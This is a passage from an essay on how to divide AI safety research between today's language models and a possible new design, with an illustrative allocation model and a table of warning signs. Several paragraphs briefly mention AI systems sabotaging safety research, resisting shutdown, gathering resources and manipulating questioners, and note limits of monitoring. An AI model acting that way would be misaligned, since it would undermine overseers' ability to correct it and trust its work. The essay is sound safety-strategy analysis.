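Albanie told Filan that DeepMind will very probably revise the plan within its five-year horizon. He also said that the company keeps some variety in its research because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Some of this work, he said, would make little sense if progress were very fast. The variety is mainly useful if AGI arrives late. It could also help if a new design appears, because slow theoretical work usually depends less on the details of today's models.

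Work on the present design might help with a later one more directly. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over much of safety research before superintelligence arrives, so that each aligned system helps to align the next, a process they call bootstrapping. A trustworthy transformer could in principle help align a successor with a different architecture. It would need good motives, because monitoring and access limits can't make a misaligned system do its best at research, even if they stop it from doing severe harm. People would also find it hard to tell whether such a system had sabotaged the work.

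### Christiano's case for known methods

The case for concentrating on known methods is older than today's language models. In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for safety work on "prosaic AGI", his name for AGI that developers build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning. One of his examples was an automated company that maximises its profit. It might outcompete human firms at making products, but also at lobbying and extortion. Nobody knew how to train it to pursue what its shareholders wanted instead of an easily calculated score.

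Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent, which was enough for his argument. He argued that researchers could already write code that might become such a system with enough compute, so they could study how to align it now. He saw no point in waiting, because if AGI required no new ideas, researchers would learn little they needed to know in the meantime.

He also gave an upper limit on how much productivity researchers lose by not knowing a design's details. Suppose a safety method works only for one version of a design, and the most likely version has probability p. Researchers who prepare for that version have a chance p of being right, so learning the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as productive. If p is one half, knowing would at most double their productivity. For an unknown design, p may be very small, so knowing could help far more, which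 is a reason to wait.

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later. An early AGI is more likely to use known methods, which strengthens his case for working on prosaic AGI. He also expected any other kind of AGI to share many techniques with the prosaic kind. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that this would be very hard to show, and that strong evidence for it would be valuable because it would give developers a reason to coordinate on a different approach.

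The argument is much stronger now than in 2016, because systems built from known methods have become much more capable. It supports devoting a large share of safety work to the present design, but it doesn't show that nearly all of it should go there.

### Gauthier's horses

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned whether safety work on present systems would still be relevant when powerful AI arrived. His example was New York in the 1890s, where more than 100,000 horses moved people and goods. Their manure turned to dust when it was dry and flooded the streets when it was wet, and the flies it attracted helped spread typhoid. The average working horse lasted less than three years, and many carcasses stayed in the street.

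Banning horses would have stalled the city's growth, so it made sense to deal with the waste. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carts took manure away, and factories made glue and fertiliser from the carcasses. These measures only reduced the problem until electric trams and cars ended it. Cars also brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no planner of the 1890s could have prepared for.

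Gauthier drew two warnings from this. Researchers may work on a problem that later disappears, as the manure did. They may also choose a lasting problem but find solutions that become obsolete. Collisions killed people in both the horse and car eras, but the measures that protected pedestrians from runaway horses had nothing in common with airbags and traffic lights.

The comparison understates the value of the cleaners' work. People had to live beside horses until cars came, and typhoid was dangerous in the meantime. Safety work on language models is likewise worth doing for as long as people rely on them, even if a different design reaches AGI.

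Evidence from AI itself is mixed on whether safety work carries over to new designs. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn language models into assistants, so it worked despite a change of both architecture and task. Interpretability work carried over less well. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), the alignment theorist John Wentworth points out that Chris Olah's team did impressive work on image networks and then had to start almost from scratch on transformers. Cammarata's more recent finding that people can understand most neurons in both kinds of network suggests that the next restart could be easier.

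Gauthier also listed features of machine learning that he expected to be mostly obsolete within decades, including the separation of training from use and learning by gradient descent. Eight years later, both are still standard. He accepted that the most philosophical safety research would carry over to a new paradigm, but doubted that most technical work would.

### Starting before the design looks important

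Byrnes thinks researchers should prepare for the next paradigm while it is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier, because he estimates that a design could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less. He expects the next design to resemble the brain, so researchers can begin by studying brains. A machine learning researcher who started studying neuroscience only when the design began to seem relevant might spend most of the remaining time learning the subject. The preparation he proposes also includes alignment methods and procedures for testing a dangerous system in isolation.

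He doesn't expect AI to make up for a late start on safety work. In his view, language models will remain research tools. A system of the new kind might be able to do alignment research, but he argues that by then it could invent superintelligence even more easily, because that would take only a little more experimenting, while alignment would still require new concepts and foreseeing unfamiliar problems. If he is right, DeepMind's bootstrapping would fail when the paradigm changes.

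The leading developer could slow down and use its lead to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best, and only if nobody else learned how the algorithm worked. The gradual scenario that Greenblatt expects would leave more time, because researchers could learn what to prepare for from weaker versions of the new design. The value of early work therefore depends heavily on how fast the change happens, and also on whether the next design resembles the brain, which is far from certain.

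### Results that would hold for any design

Theorists hope to avoid guessing the design. Wentworth's model for this is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Her proof applied only to classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics.

Wentworth looks for similar principles about abstraction, the way a mind keeps a summary of something and discards the details. According to his Telephone Theorem, when information passes through a very long chain of steps, each piece of it either survives perfectly or disappears completely in the limit. He expects some version of this to outlast his present definitions of "information" and "distance".

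He doesn't try to jump straight to the next paradigm, because too many are possible and he has too little information to choose between them. But he thinks ignoring it would be a mistake, and in 2022 he expected it within five years. He compares the situation to his time in start-ups, which had about two years to show results but replaced most of their code within one. What they had learned about their users outlasted the code. He advises interpretability researchers to look for tools that work on both image and text models.

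Genewein and colleagues also recommend fundamental research that doesn't depend on the paradigm, because they consider it nearly impossible to predict what a paradigm shift would involve. Some results of this kind already exist. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its architecture. Theorists have described agents that would be indifferent to interruption or would cooperate with correction. Even a system that only answers questions has an incentive to manipulate people into asking questions with more predictable answers if it tries to minimise its future prediction errors.

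These results help researchers recognise dangers in an unfamiliar system, but they don't yet provide many safeguards. Genewein and colleagues say turning the theory of safe interruption into practical guarantees for frontier systems is still an open problem. Some ideas may still apply to a new design even if their current implementations don't. Albanie said a system based on Bayesian reasoning, which updates explicit probabilities as evidence comes in, would force DeepMind to rethink much of its plan. Filan suggested such a system could still treat the overseers' feedback as evidence about what they want, and Albanie agreed.

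Governments can make similar investments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, partly because none of these depends on a particular architecture. An official who knows how to organise a test of an unfamiliar system would be useful whatever design AI systems use.

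### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. All the numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates. Let p be the chance that AGI comes from a new design, c the share of present safety work that carries over to it, and q the chance that people who prepare for a new design prepare for the right one. Suppose that p is 0.3, c is 0.4 and q is 0.2. Each kind of work then gets a weight equal to the chance that it is useful:

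present work = (1 − p) + p × c = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82

new-design work = p × q = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

If every hour of work achieved the same amount, everyone should work on the present design. But the first people in a field can choose its easiest and most important problems, so returns fall as more people join. A common way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of effort brings the same additional benefit. The value of one more hour is then proportional to the weight divided by the share of effort already in the field. With 95 per cent of effort on the present design and 5 per cent on new ones, roughly the split that Byrnes describes, the values are

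0.82 / 0.95 = 0.86 for present work and 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 for new-design work.

The next hour is therefore worth about 40 per cent more if spent on new designs. But if q is only 0.1, the value of new-design work falls to 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, and the next hour should go to the present design. The two options are equally valuable when q is about 0.14.

The best share of safety work for new designs is p × q divided by the sum of the two weights. At that share, another hour is worth the same in either field. The table shows how the share changes with each assumption.

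| Assumptions | Value of one more hour on the present design | Value of one more hour on new designs | Best share for new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, c = 0.4, q = 0.2 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 6.8% |
| Right design harder to guess (q = 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.6 | 3.5% |
| Right design easier to guess (q = 0.5) | 0.86 | 3.0 | 15.5% |
| Little work carries over (c = 0.1) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 7.6% |
| Most work carries over (c = 0.8) | 0.99 | 1.2 | 6.0% |
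| AGI more likely to need a new design (p = 0.5) | 0.74 | 2.0 | 12.5% |

Gauthier and Christiano disagree mainly about c, which hardly affects the best share. Even if almost nothing carries over, researchers gain little by leaving work on the present design, which is 70 per cent likely to matter, to work on an unknown one, because they will probably study the wrong design. The best share depends much more on q, so Byrnes's case for early work is strongest where he claims to know that the next design will resemble the brain.

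Small errors in the split do little harm. In the first case, raising the share for new designs from 5 per cent to the ideal 6.8 per cent would help as much as increasing all safety work by about 0.3 per cent. But if new designs received only 1 per cent of effort, the field would need almost 8 per cent more work in total to make up for it.

Here p is the chance that AGI itself comes from a new design, which can't be higher than the chance that such a design appears before AGI. Astral Codex Ten's 25 per cent is the chance that a new paradigm appears within three to five years, so it is not an estimate of p.

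General theory would need its own weight. If an hour of it did a tenth as much good as an hour of well-aimed work, whatever the design, its weight would be 0.1, which is more than the 0.06 for work on particular new designs. Nobody has measured how useful such theory is, so the figure shows only that modest results could justify it if they applied to every design.

The model also leaves out differences in danger. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would be much harder to align, an hour of preparation for one might prevent twice as much harm, which would raise the best share in the first case from 6.8 to about 13 per cent. But the model also assumes that researchers are interchangeable, and a language model specialist who moved into neuroscience might contribute little for a year or more.

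The calculation also omits timing. Once people know what the new design is, q rises from 0.2 to 1, and an hour of work becomes five times as valuable. That is a good reason to wait only if years, rather than weeks, will remain at that point. The most valuable early work is therefore work that nobody can speed up later, such as training specialists and building a basic understanding of how motives form in a system that learns from scratch.

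Finally, present work can change the other numbers. Well-aligned language models could help supervise a new system, which would raise c. They could also help someone find the new design sooner, which would raise p.

### Safety research that could bring a new design sooner

Knowing how the cortex learns would help safety researchers predict how a brain-like system would behave, but it would also give developers the algorithm they need to build one. Byrnes hopes that the people now looking for this algorithm will keep failing until someone has a much better plan for making such a system safe.

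Work on controlling a new kind of system can also make it more useful. A method that stopped a continual learner from losing old skills might keep its good behaviour stable, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to using such a learner. General theory carries some of the same risk. Wentworth values principles partly because they narrow the search for the next framework, as the principles of classical physics did for quantum mechanics. A principle that ruled out many wrong theories of intelligence could help developers as much as safety researchers.

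In the allocation model, this harm is subtracted from the 0.06 for new-design work. If it cancels more than about 28 per cent of the benefit, the next hour should go to the present design. The size of the harm depends on how many people are already looking. If 100 researchers would find an algorithm in ten years, adding five safety researchers who work at the same rate would shorten the search by about half a year on average. The main danger, which this average obscures, is that one of the five makes the decisive discovery.

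Byrnes does not think secrecy is an easy answer. If news of a working method spread, many groups could soon try to build the system, leaving little time for safety work. But secrecy would prevent outsiders from assessing the risk and leave few researchers able to work on alignment.

Some types of work are much more dangerous than others. Plans for isolating a dangerous system, or tests that a laboratory could run on any learner, reveal almost nothing about how to build such a system. Research into the drives that make people care about one another is also fairly safe, because it concerns what people want more than how they learn. Building better learners to study them is the riskiest. Researchers could reasonably publish their tests and evidence of danger, but keep improvements to the learning algorithm within a small group until someone has assessed them.

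### Warning signs and what they should trigger

Planners can revise the division of effort over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI becoming able to complete multi-week software projects on its own. It also warns against trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. A trigger is more useful if it starts an investigation that people have agreed on beforehand.

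The indicators it proposes cover reasoning, automated research, economic effects, investment in compute, and abilities that matter for national security. They would show whether the present approach is running into limits, but none directly tracks the arrival of another design. The table suggests three signs that do.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | First response | Response if the sign holds up |
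|---|---|---|---|
| A steeper scaling curve than the transformer's | Better tuning of the new design | Independent runs of both designs over a wide range of compute | Revise forecasts and test existing safety measures on the new design |
| High ability from little data | Training on very similar tasks | Replication, and trials on unrelated tasks | Isolate the system and test it for dangerous abilities |
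| Experienced researchers and money moving to one approach | Fashion, or disappointment with present methods | Ask the laboratories what they are building and how they would keep it safe | Move safety researchers and funding to that approach |

A steeper curve is hard to see in small experiments. Suppose again that two designs start level and have scaling exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. After a tenfold increase in compute, the second design's loss is only 2.3 per cent lower, a difference that careful tuning could easily produce or hide. After a thousandfold increase, it is 6.7 per cent lower. A planner should therefore ask for tests over at least a thousandfold range of compute before changing a forecast. A public body or a large company may have to pay for the bigger runs.

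A warning from 2025 shows how hard the second sign is to judge. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-weight network from the company Sapient that had achieved striking results on ARC puzzles with about 1,000 training examples. The post gave a 75 per cent chance that by 1 February 2026 this line of research would produce a language model as good as GPT-4 with at most a tenth as many weights. It asked the safety community to move some resources away from language models, study the new architectures and contact the laboratories developing them.

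Readers were sceptical. One set up a prediction market, which stood at 12 per cent and later at 9. Another pointed out that AlphaZero had about as many weights as the model and also excelled at one narrow kind of task. Others said that the developers would have shown any results they had on language. Someone who read the code suspected that the model had also trained on the evaluation tasks. Transformers still led the field when the deadline passed.

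The alarm was still worth some attention. A 10 per cent chance of such a model would justify a few weeks of replication and some conversations with Sapient, though not a large move of researchers. Another invented example shows how the response could grow with the evidence. Suppose that a planner gives a certain design a 5 per cent chance of being the next paradigm, and that a warning sign appears for 80 per cent of real successors and 10 per cent of other designs. One sign raises the chance to

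(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 per cent.

A second, independent sign raises it to 77 per cent. One sign would then justify tests, and two would justify reassigning people. But in practice signs are rarely independent, because funders and researchers often respond to the same impressive result.

The movement of money and people is the least reliable of the three signs. Investors have already put large sums into companies that are looking for alternatives, so a planner should watch for changes, such as several teams dropping their different approaches to pursue the same one. In Byrnes's scenario the decisive research is cheap, and investors might notice it too late for their investments to serve as a warning. A group suddenly stopping publication might be a better sign, although companies also do this for ordinary commercial reasons.

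The reviews need to be frequent. If they were yearly, half of a two-year transition could pass before anyone acted, and a shorter one could begin and end between reviews. A laboratory could also apply DeepMind's idea of measures that are ready at any time. It could keep an isolated computer system, a set of tests that don't require language, and a list of specialists who have agreed to help, and put all of them to work within days of a convincing result.
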